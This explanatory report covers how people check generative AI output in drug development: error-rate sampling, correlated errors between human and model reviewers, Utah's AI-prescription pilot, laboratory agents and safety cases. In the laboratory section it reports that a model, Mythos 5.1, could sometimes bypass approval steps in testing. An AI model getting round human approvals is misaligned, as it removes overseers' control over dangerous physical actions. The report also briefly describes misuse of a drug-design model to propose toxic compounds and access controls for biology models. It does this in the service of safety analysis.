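When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the bound for 300 items with no errors rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

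An upper bound of 1% on the error rate may be good enough for misspelled place names, but it is of little use for an error that could kill someone. If one item in 10,000 contains such an error, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. The company would need to check about 30,000 items and find no such errors to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who catches only 30% of errors has in effect checked 90 items in a sample of 300, so a clean sample gives an upper bound of 3.3%. People who check a sample should therefore work more slowly than usual, with the source open. The result applies only to the same version of the tool, used on similar material.

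Where a sample comes from can matter as much as its size. In the earlier example of sorting 10,000 side-effect reports, the software wrongly labeled 25 serious reports as not serious. A random sample of 300 from the "not serious" pile would have about a 59% chance of including at least one of them. If staff instead drew the 300 from all the reports, some would come from the serious pile, which specialists read anyway.

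People make errors too, so finding some in an AI tool's work doesn't always mean the tool is bad. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a similar problem in a study of an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, and if none had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group regardless of the drug, so they added comparison groups of other patients. A company that samples AI-written case histories could mix in some that people wrote, without telling the checker which are which.

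Checking a sample helps estimate the error rate but corrects very few errors. Someone who checks 10% of the output and catches 70% of the errors in it has removed 7% of all the errors. The benefit comes from what the company does with that estimate, such as withdrawing the tool or returning to full review.

### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer can raise the catch rate. If each reviewer catches 70% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same 9% (30% of 30%) and together they catch 91%.

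Two reviewers usually miss some of the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 20 of every 100 errors can be found only by checking the source, and that both reviewers read only the draft. If each catches 70 errors, all from the other 80, each misses one in eight of those. Together they miss the 20 hidden errors and about one more (80 × ⅛ × ⅛). The pair therefore catches 79% and misses about 21 errors, more than twice the 9 expected if their misses were unrelated. If both can edit the text, the second reviewer may also introduce errors into passages the first left correct.

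Using a second language model as the reviewer is cheaper, but it has the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

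These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that a second model misses the first one's error. They matter because a model is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A company with such a checker would get a lower *d* and a higher *f* than it expected.

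*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The models in both studies are now old, but newer work with open models has also found related errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs drawn from 15 models judged whether fixed claims were true, and both models in a pair judged 13.3% of the false claims to be true. The researchers also read the models' judgments from their internal activity. On that measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Choosing a checker from another family therefore seems worthwhile, but it does not make the two models' errors independent.

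A second check probably helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. One person can compare the draft with the source while software looks for missing sections, so each may catch errors the other misses. To measure how well the two checks work together, the company should plant errors and count how many get past both. Multiplying the two separate miss rates will usually underestimate the share of errors that both checks miss.

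### Utah's staged plan for AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how these choices look in practice, though in patient care rather than drug development. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering adults in the state AI-issued prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the company relief from some state rules for twelve months. The agreement is not an endorsement, and the company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

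Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The table follows the company's description, quoted in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026). The last column applies the rule of three, assuming that each patient has one prescription and that physicians miss no errors.

| Stage | What physicians check | Upper 95% bound if they find no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
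| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| After that | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 1% after about 3,000 prescriptions |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The difference affects how long a patient might use the wrong cream, but not what reviewers can detect with a sample of a given size.

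The plan is well suited to finding common faults. If the AI chose an unsuitable cream for 5% of patients, the first 100 cases would almost certainly include at least one such error. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 patients and a 39% chance among 500. In the third stage, the monthly sample would have a 90% chance of missing any single error. The company also reviews cases with side effects, which should reveal some of those errors. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who don't improve go to a clinician. A wrong diagnosis could still go unnoticed for weeks if the patient thinks the cream needs more time.

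To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no serious adverse events. The agreement target is a loose test with 100 cases, because an AI that physicians would disagree with 7% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of meeting it. The requirement for no serious adverse events is easier still to meet, because acne creams rarely cause one even when they are the wrong choice. The AI and physicians can also agree and both be wrong, because physicians who judge from the same face scan and questionnaire cannot see what those leave out.

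Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That many cases could reveal much rarer errors than the first 100 patients can, if somebody checked them independently.

The limits on what the AI may prescribe probably protect patients more than the samples do. It chooses from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne, so even an undetected error is unlikely to be grave. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic covers a wider range of drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI that renews 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians are to review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of these 1,250 cases contained a serious error, the overall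 rate of serious error would probably be below 0.24%. But 1,250 cases spread evenly over 192 drugs would be six or seven per drug, far too few to show that any one drug is safe to renew this way. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorizing every request in November.

Utah may soon define what counts as review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state posted on November 24. For "meaningful review", a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count, so the second and third stages of Nolla's plan would fall short. Systems without meaningful review could still run under a temporary agreement with the state, as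 Nolla's does. The draft also rules out review by clinicians whose workload or lack of information keeps them from assessing each output properly. Even the first stage could fail that test if the physicians approved every prescription without having time to look at the photographs.

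## Human approval before something is made or run

Where an AI's output leads to a dangerous or irreversible act, somebody has to check it beforehand. A company can withdraw a bad summary after somebody approves it, but it may not be able to undo a bad experiment once a flask has caught fire or a volunteer has swallowed the dose. Checking a sample of past decisions, as Nolla's physicians will do in Utah, shows how often an AI errs but doesn't protect the first person it harms.

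The approver also has to consider conditions that a document review would not cover, such as the scale of the reaction and the equipment in the room. A reaction that slightly warms a small flask can overheat a large one, because a thousand times the volume has only about a hundred times the surface through which to lose heat. A correct written procedure may still be dangerous at that scale, or in a room without a fume hood.

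Approval should therefore apply to one exact structure, amount and set of equipment. Early on, one agent in AstraZeneca's ChatInvent sometimes cut off the end of a molecule's text code when passing it on. If that happened after a chemist had approved the design, the laboratory could make a compound that nobody had approved. Software can prevent this by comparing the order with the approved version and stopping if they differ.

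Most physical steps in drug discovery are harmless, and a chemist who had to approve every transfer of liquid would soon approve them without checking. It makes more sense to base approval requirements on the worst plausible outcome of each step.

### Turning a drug-design model towards harm

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that they had used a model for designing medicines to design toxic compounds instead, to find out how easily someone could misuse such software. The model quickly proposed many compounds that it predicted to be highly toxic.

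Nobody made or tested the compounds. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the demonstration shows how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that they are as toxic as predicted.

Urbina and colleagues proposed several controls that depend on people: more ethics training for science and computing students, a way to report suspected misuse to the authorities, and online interfaces through which a model's owner controls access. Controlling access would not have stopped their own demonstration, because it came from a drug-discovery company that used its own software and would pass almost any background check.

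Anyone who wanted to use such a design would still have to make it. That takes materials, equipment and skill, and a colleague, supplier or contract laboratory may ask what the work is for. Better models could remove some of these opportunities to ask. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* warns that models trained on biological data increasingly let users replace laboratory trial and error with prediction.

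### Who may use the strongest biology models

Anthropic now offers one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification program.

The company splits access by user because the text of a request often does not reveal whether the user wants to develop a medicine or cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

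In Fable 5, a smaller AI system screened each request and sent protected topics to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. At launch, it sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5. An update in August reduced these transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday health and educational questions. Questions about toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development.

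A drug company that has tested one model may therefore get some of its answers from another. Users can see when the switch happens, but the company would need to test both models and record which one produced each answer.

The weaker model, Opus 5.5, also needs safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug. On that task at least, switching users to Opus would offer little protection if Opus answered every request.

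These designs can work outside a computer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that two outside organizations tested proteins designed by the previous version, Mythos 5.1. Nearly half bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. A protein that binds to its target is still far from a working medicine, but chemists and biologists will have more designs worth making and will have to decide which ones to make.

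OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate, restricted model for biology and drug discovery. The company released it in April to approved US businesses and in September to eligible organizations worldwide. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure settings. Amgen and Moderna are among the customers.

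A second OpenAI program covers biology work with its general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the activities in their approved application. It also requires them to put somebody in charge of monitoring access and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

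Both companies mainly approve organizations. An earlier Anthropic document describes staff checking an applicant's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security before giving it access to a model without the usual filters. After approval, individual requests get much less human attention. Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Nobody at either company approves each molecule, so the customer decides what its laboratory makes.

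The announcements don't include how many applicants the companies refused or how much misuse they later found, so the vetting is hard to judge. It probably deters casual misuse, but it is less useful against a trusted employee with bad intentions, which may be why OpenAI's terms require controls on insiders.

Vetting also cannot cover models that anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that over a hundred scientists from several countries want stricter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training. Those controls would apply before a model exists, so they could limit downloadable models too.

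Restricting access can disadvantage honest researchers. A small laboratory may do harmless work but lack the security staff and written policies that a large drug company can show. The AI companies may also have a commercial interest in who gets access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory and wants to find treatments for rare diseases. The company could therefore have to decide whether a competitor may use its best model.

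### What people approve when AI runs the laboratory

Accidents can happen without bad intentions when nobody notices a hazard. LabSafety Bench, a test developed mainly at the University of Notre Dame, includes multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. Of the 19 models tested, none scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in the scenarios. The commercial models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the scenarios are a better guide to real use because a chemist planning an experiment has no list of options to choose from. All of the tested models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

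AI agents have started to operate lab equipment. Anthropic is testing the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to control devices such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid dispensers. Each device has a file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the software enforces. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a heavy robot arm whose manufacturer limits the speeds and angles an AI may use.

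Such a limit is a hard check, and it works even if the agent has misunderstood the task. But it protects only against dangers the manufacturer foresaw, and the manufacturer doesn't know what will be in the tube. A heater limited to 80 °C may be safe for a sample in water but dangerous for one in a flammable solvent. Somebody who knows the chemistry has to set a lower limit for the solvent experiment.

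In the early projects, people and agents divided the work in several ways. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated equipment that measures the effect of different doses, and the experiments ran about three times faster than before. An agent at the University of Washington watches a DNA-copying reaction and stops it at the right moment. At Genentech, researchers tried the system on a routine measurement of protein concentration. Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs, and the researchers had to explain that the problem was physical.

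A mistake in any of these experiments would normally waste some samples and an afternoon, so it is reasonable to let an agent run them without approval at every step. But they provide little evidence about whether an agent could safely run a reaction that might explode. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used an agent to develop software that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. Seven failures in 1,000 attempts are a nuisance with a laser, but could cause seven fires if the task were cooling a dangerous reaction.

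How an agent works also affects what a person can approve. When an agent decides each step as it goes, the approver can agree only to a goal and limits, because the later steps haven't been decided. In Anthropic's tests, Claude first learned to align a laser by making small adjustments and watching the beam through a camera. It then wrote a fixed script that did the whole job as a single command. A scientist can read a similar script for a chemical procedure, test it with water and approve it before anyone adds the real chemicals. However, a fixed script won't respond to a problem such as foaming unless someone anticipated it.

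The approval step should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Anthropic found in testing that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approvals, so a heater that stays off until a person turns a key is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to ask before heating. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* recommends checking whether the standard can restrict each agent to the access it needs, record what it does and fail safely. In a laboratory, switching everything off is not always safe, because some reactions become dangerous when the stirring or cooling stops.

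### Before the first human dose

The strictest approvals come before a new drug is given to a person. They are much older than generative AI, and none was designed to find its errors. The table covers the US system.

| Gate | Basis for the decision | An AI error it can reveal | An AI error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | The compound's effects in animals | A false prediction that the compound is safe | A harm that occurs only in people |
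| Regulator | The company's application | A summary that disagrees with the submitted data | Data that are wrong or missing at the source |
| Ethics committee | The trial plan, consent form and a summary of the evidence | A consent form that omits a known risk | A wrong figure repeated in every document |
| Investigator, the physician running the trial | The same summary, then the volunteer's condition | An implausible dose, or a reaction to it | A plausible wrong dose, until somebody reacts |

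Animal studies are a strong check on AI predictions because they test the compound itself. The standard studies also examine organs such as the liver and heart, regardless of what a model predicted. In the faulty-processor experiment by Yi and colleagues, two compounds labeled as blockers of a heart channel advanced without a test. If they had been real drug candidates, the heart-safety tests that companies normally run before a first human dose would probably have revealed the problem.

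US Good Laboratory Practice rules also require a quality assurance unit to confirm that the final report of each of these studies reflects the raw data. If an AI drafts the report and changes a number, the unit is responsible for catching the error and has the records to do so. This check doesn't cover mistakes in a summary that somebody writes later for the application.

Such a mistake can affect the dose. Suppose the highest harmless dose was 50 mg per kg of body weight in rats and 20 in dogs. One standard FDA method divides the rat figure by 6.2 and the dog figure by 1.8 to allow for body size, which gives about 8 and 11 mg/kg for a person. The company normally takes the lower figure and divides it by at least ten for safety, so the first dose would be at most about 0.8 mg/kg.

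Now suppose an AI-written summary gives the rat dose as 500, a tenfold error. The dog figure is then the lower one, so the first dose is based on it and rises to 1.1 mg/kg, an increase of just over a third instead of tenfold.

An omission could do more damage. Suppose the dogs had tremors at 20 mg/kg and were unharmed only at 5, but the summary leaves out the tremors. Every number in the summary would still look reasonable. The first dose should be about 0.3 mg/kg, but the volunteers would get 0.8, which would reduce the safety factor from ten to about three and a half.

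In principle, the regulator has the best chance of finding this. A US application must include detailed data from the animal safety studies, so an FDA toxicologist can compare the summary with the tables. The agency has 30 days to object before the trial may begin. The larger Takeda application that Eser and colleagues used had 18,870 pages of supporting reports, or 629 pages per day of the review. Several specialists share the work, but they too have to choose what to check.

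The ethics committee and the investigator usually rely on the investigator's brochure, the company's summary of what it knows about the drug. Neither normally sees the full animal data, so a mistake in the brochure can affect both approvals. If the brochure omits tremors seen in animals, for example, the committee may approve a consent form that omits them too, and the investigator won't know to watch for them.

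A drug trial can harm people even when its documents are correct. In London in 2006, six healthy men became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. AI played no part, and no review of the paperwork could have supplied the missing human data. Staff had given the men the drug within minutes of one another, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others.

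European guidance now advises giving a new drug to one person and waiting before treating the others. The investigator can stop the trial if that person becomes ill, whether the cause is unexpected biology or a wrong number in the brochure. This protects the later volunteers, but not the first, from an error that every earlier check missed.

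## The safety argument and the objections to it

No check in drug development stops every error, so a company that uses generative AI needs to explain why its checks together make that use safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear, defense and car industries have used safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025).

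A safety case starts from a specific claim. The company that makes hydralazine might claim that when one version of a model drafts case histories from English emails, fewer than one in 1,000 names the wrong suspect drug. The company would then set out how often the model gets the drug wrong, how many of those errors the software and the specialist catch, and which tests produced each number. The claim would not cover a new version of the model or reports in Japanese.

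### Five premises

The general argument for having people check generative AI in drug development has five premises:

1. Generative AI makes errors that look right.
2. Some of these errors can reach decisions that harm patients and are hard to undo.
3. Software checks, experiments and trials do not stop all of them.
4. Qualified people stop enough of the rest to justify the cost.
5. Someone has to be answerable for the result.

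If the first four hold for a particular use, a qualified person should check the output before it takes effect. The need for someone accountable is a separate and weaker reason to have a person read the output, because a company could meet that need by naming a director who never reads a draft.

The premises rest on different amounts of evidence:

| Premise | What researchers have measured | What remains a judgment |
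|---|---|---|
| Errors look right | Error rates for several tasks, such as data extraction and synthesis steps | Whether those rates apply to a newer model or another task |
| Errors can harm patients | Very little, since nobody seems to have counted AI errors that reached patients through drug development | How an error could get from a draft to a dose |
| Other checks miss some errors | The performance of a few single checks, such as GSK's drug-name rule | How much a company's whole series of checks misses |
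| People stop enough of the rest | Catch rates for physicians, radiologists and pharmacists | Whether chemists and safety specialists do as well, and what a caught error is worth |
| Someone has to be answerable | Nothing that could settle it | Who should answer, which is a legal and moral choice |

The claim about errors is the best supported, but people make plausible errors too. In the otto-SR test, researchers got about 20% of data points wrong and the AI about 7%. Requiring a check on the AI's table but not on the researcher's would be inconsistent.

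However, companies do check important human work. Quality units review batch records no matter who wrote them. An AI tool can also repeat one mistake on a scale that a person rarely reaches. The fair comparison is between the errors that remain in human work and in AI work after the usual checks on each.

### When the AI does better alone

A more serious objection to the claim that people stop enough errors is that people seem to make a good AI worse on some tasks. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were deceptive. One group saw predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time, but overruled it so often that the group was right only 76% of the time.

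The result is milder in medical diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, in which a customized version of GPT combined its assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where the two differed. Clinicians who gave their view after the AI averaged 85% accuracy, those who gave it first averaged 82%, and those with ordinary resources averaged 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2024 trial where access to a language model did not significantly help physicians, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without access.

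*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes mathematically how a reviewer can make things worse. In its model, a person combines their own information with the AI's without accounting for the overlap. For example, a chemist may have learned a reaction from a published paper that was also in a language model's training data. If the chemist treats the language model's agreement as independent evidence, they will be too confident in the plan.

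The paper proves that, with this bias, a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than with the person. How capable it has to be depends on the overlap. If the overlap is small, the person still adds something, so the AI has to be better than the person by some margin before it does better alone. If the overlap is large, the AI does better alone as soon as it is better than the person, and the two together don't beat both the person alone and the AI alone at any level of AI ability.

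This is a good argument against asking people to approve drafts by rereading them. It is a weaker argument against using a reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't, such as a chemist who has run the reaction before and knows that it fails when the solvent is damp.

The results also depend on what the researchers count. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used AI to mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. They usually did no better than the AI alone at marking individual events. But those who checked their own scoring with an AI that explained its output often came closer than the AI alone to the correct total, which matters more for the diagnosis. According to the paper, people also handle unusual cases better than AI does. An average over typical cases would hide most of that advantage.

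Revising a draft may also differ from choosing an answer. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compares explanations of end-of-life care written by physicians, by a chatbot, and by physicians who revised the chatbot's drafts. The revised drafts got the highest ratings. They scored only 0.3 points higher than the physicians' own texts on a five-point scale for medical validity, but 1.1 points higher for empathy. These ratings were opinions about simulated cases, and nobody counted the errors the physicians removed.

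None of these experiments used a task from drug development. A current model may well extract data from published trials better without a reviewer, and a company that shows this with its own documents should stop reviewing every data point. For judging side effects, the evidence supports keeping a reviewer. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* concludes that the models' output is still too inconsistent for autonomous use in high-stakes decisions, although many of the models behind that conclusion are old.

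### The clinical record of AI-designed drugs

Another objection is that people catch some errors, but this doesn't matter much in discovery because laboratory tests, animal studies or human trials will rule out a bad molecule anyway. The record of AI-designed drugs is still short, but it shows how well this testing works.

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, is the closest. In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. It also completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, an approved drug of the same type. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster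 hope in Q1* (2026).

People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The drug's approval would therefore provide little evidence about generative AI. Rentosertib is a better test because Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The first patient in its phase III trial took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

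Jayatunga and colleagues wrote the most cited analysis of AI-discovered drugs as a group. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase I and four of ten in phase II. At those rates, about 35% of AI-discovered drugs would get through both phases. At the historical rates that ProMarket cites, about half in phase I and 40% in phase II, 20% would.

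With so few drugs, the true rates could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 97% for phase I and from 12% to 74% for phase II. The FDA estimates that about 70% of all drugs move on from phase I, which is within the phase I interval for AI-discovered drugs.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, made a fairer comparison by matching AI programs at small companies with other programs at companies of the same size. Over three years, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in phase I, a substantially higher rate than the other programs, but success rates in phase II were about equal. This cohort was also small.

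The usual explanation for this pattern is that the phases test different things. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies handle it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI may have become good at designing molecules without becoming better at choosing targets. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, offer an explanation less favorable to AI. They note that most AI programs work on well-understood diseases and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems, so their drugs might have done well in phase I without AI.

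The phase I record also does not show what AI can do without reviewers, because the successes came from people and AI working together. Chemists chose among the generated compounds for rentosertib, and other companies presumably did the same. Nobody knows how the rejected molecules would have performed.

### What the trials catch and what they miss

Trials do stop drugs that fail to help. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion found limited efficacy for its drug REC-994 and that Exscientia ended a cancer program after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of that type did little. Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). A chemist who spent another hour checking any of these molecules would probably not have predicted the result.

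But patients can die if problems aren't found until trials. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based simulation and machine learning, stopped work on the cancer drug SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths in phase I. Fierce Biotech's *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths* notes that executives had earlier described the drug's profile as favorable. There is no sign that a software error caused the deaths or that a reviewer could have prevented them. But they show how serious the harm can be when a problem is found at this stage, so it is worth having people look for errors earlier.

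A trial can also leave a safety question open. In the phase IIa trial of rentosertib, seven of the 18 patients on the most effective dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The trial report, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reports that treatment-related serious events were rare and similar across the groups. The groups were so small that the difference in serious events overall could easily be due to chance, though it could also be real.

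The later tests have two larger gaps. First, they cover only the molecules that someone chose to make, so if a model wrongly predicts that a good compound is toxic and nobody makes it, no trial will correct the error. Second, they test the drug and not the paperwork. If an AI writes the wrong temperature limit into a batch record in 2030, a trial that ended in 2028 cannot reveal the mistake. Testing the finished batch might reveal it, if the mistake affects something the laboratory measures. No later experiment would catch a wrong drug name in a safety report.

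The objection therefore holds for most early chemistry, but not for dosing, safety reports or manufacturing records. It fails for the calculation of a first human dose, even though trials follow, because the first volunteer takes the dose before the trial can show that it is wrong.

### The cost of waiting

Checking takes time, and people die while they wait for medicines. A spokesperson for Recursion told Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) that the industry's 90% failure rate "is not acceptable when patients are waiting". The company has an interest in saying so, but even short delays can matter. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, about 19 more people would die if it were delayed by a week. If the candidate has only a one-in-ten chance of approval, the expected number of deaths is about two.

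Most reviews, however, delay a drug by less than a week. A chemist can read a synthesis plan in an hour, and medical writers can correct a summary while other work continues. Roland attributes the recent slowdown in drug development to longer trials, with slow enrollment as an important cause, and to longer gaps between trials. Document review may lengthen those gaps a little, but removing it would not speed up enrollment.

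In drug safety, delay is a more immediate problem. Wu and colleagues warn that the growing number of side-effect reports strains manual review, and that both delays and errors can harm patients. Suppose a team can review 100 cases a day but receives 120. After 75 working days, 1,500 cases would be waiting. A new report handled in order would then wait 15 working days and miss the 15-day deadline for serious, unexpected reactions. If the software sorts cases correctly, reviewing the serious ones first would get most of them done on time. The team could also spend less time checking minor facts. The company could make both changes and still have a person check every serious case before it is sent out.

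*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, objects more broadly that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent, because the tools save time by doing the analysis for people and proper oversight would take that time back. The drug evidence partly contradicts this. Checking a number against a linked passage takes less time than finding it, and in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, people who verified the AI's extractions still saved a median of 41 minutes per study, with slightly fewer errors.

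But the objection is right about interpretation, because a toxicologist checking whether the drug caused the tremors in two dogs has to weigh the same evidence that the AI assessed. If the company has counted on saving most of that time, its toxicologist will have to either take longer than planned or skip the work.

### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

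A drug-safety specialist could easily end up in this position. If they have 30 seconds to check each fact and approve the case that lists hydroxyzine as the cause, the audit trail will show their name and the time of approval, but probably not that a manager had doubled their workload that month.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a related criticism of rules that require human oversight. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these rules expect of them, and that the rules then make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight.

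Vague language about human checking makes the problem worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it does not specify what the person does or achieves. A company can use the phrase whether a toxicologist recalculates every dose or a clerk only presses "approve".

These criticisms are largely right about signatures, but someone still needs to be accountable. The criticisms are a reason to hold people responsible for what they control. The person who sets the workload and chooses the software should answer for a review process that could not have worked. The specialist should answer for a particular case only if they had the source, enough time and the freedom to reject the draft. Existing law already tends in this direction, since the FDA holds the company responsible for its safety reports whatever technology it uses.

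A signature may still have some value if people read more carefully when their name is on the result. The catch-rate experiments did not test this. A company can easily test it by planting errors in two sets of drafts and asking reviewers to sign only one set.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, proposes that a company measure the success rate of human review or else state it openly as an assumption. This would satisfy much of Green's demand. If a drug company wrote "we assume that specialists catch 90% of wrong drug names" in its safety case, an inspector could at least question that figure.

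### Four ways to arrange the checking

Checking every item is the most cautious option. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a platform that does this for systematic reviews. A person approves the plan for extracting each kind of data and tests the definitions on a few papers. Two people then independently check every extracted value against the sentence it came from, and a third settles disagreements. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review also requires checking every output, and the FDA's letter to Purolea requires the same for documents from AI agents.

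The drawback is the amount of work. At 30 seconds per value, two reviewers each checking all 9,341 items in the Gartlehner study would need about 156 hours in total. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of each decision turns into rubber-stamping under that kind of pressure.

The FDA's draft guidance, the joint FDA and EMA principles and CIOMS all favor scaling review to risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests combining levels of oversight in one system, with a person approving high-stakes decisions, monitoring ordinary ones and periodically reviewing the whole system's performance. The weak point is the risk rating, because an error in an item rated low risk will get little attention. European regulators do not trust such ratings everywhere, and their draft Annex 22 would exclude generative AI from critical manufacturing work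 however much review it got.

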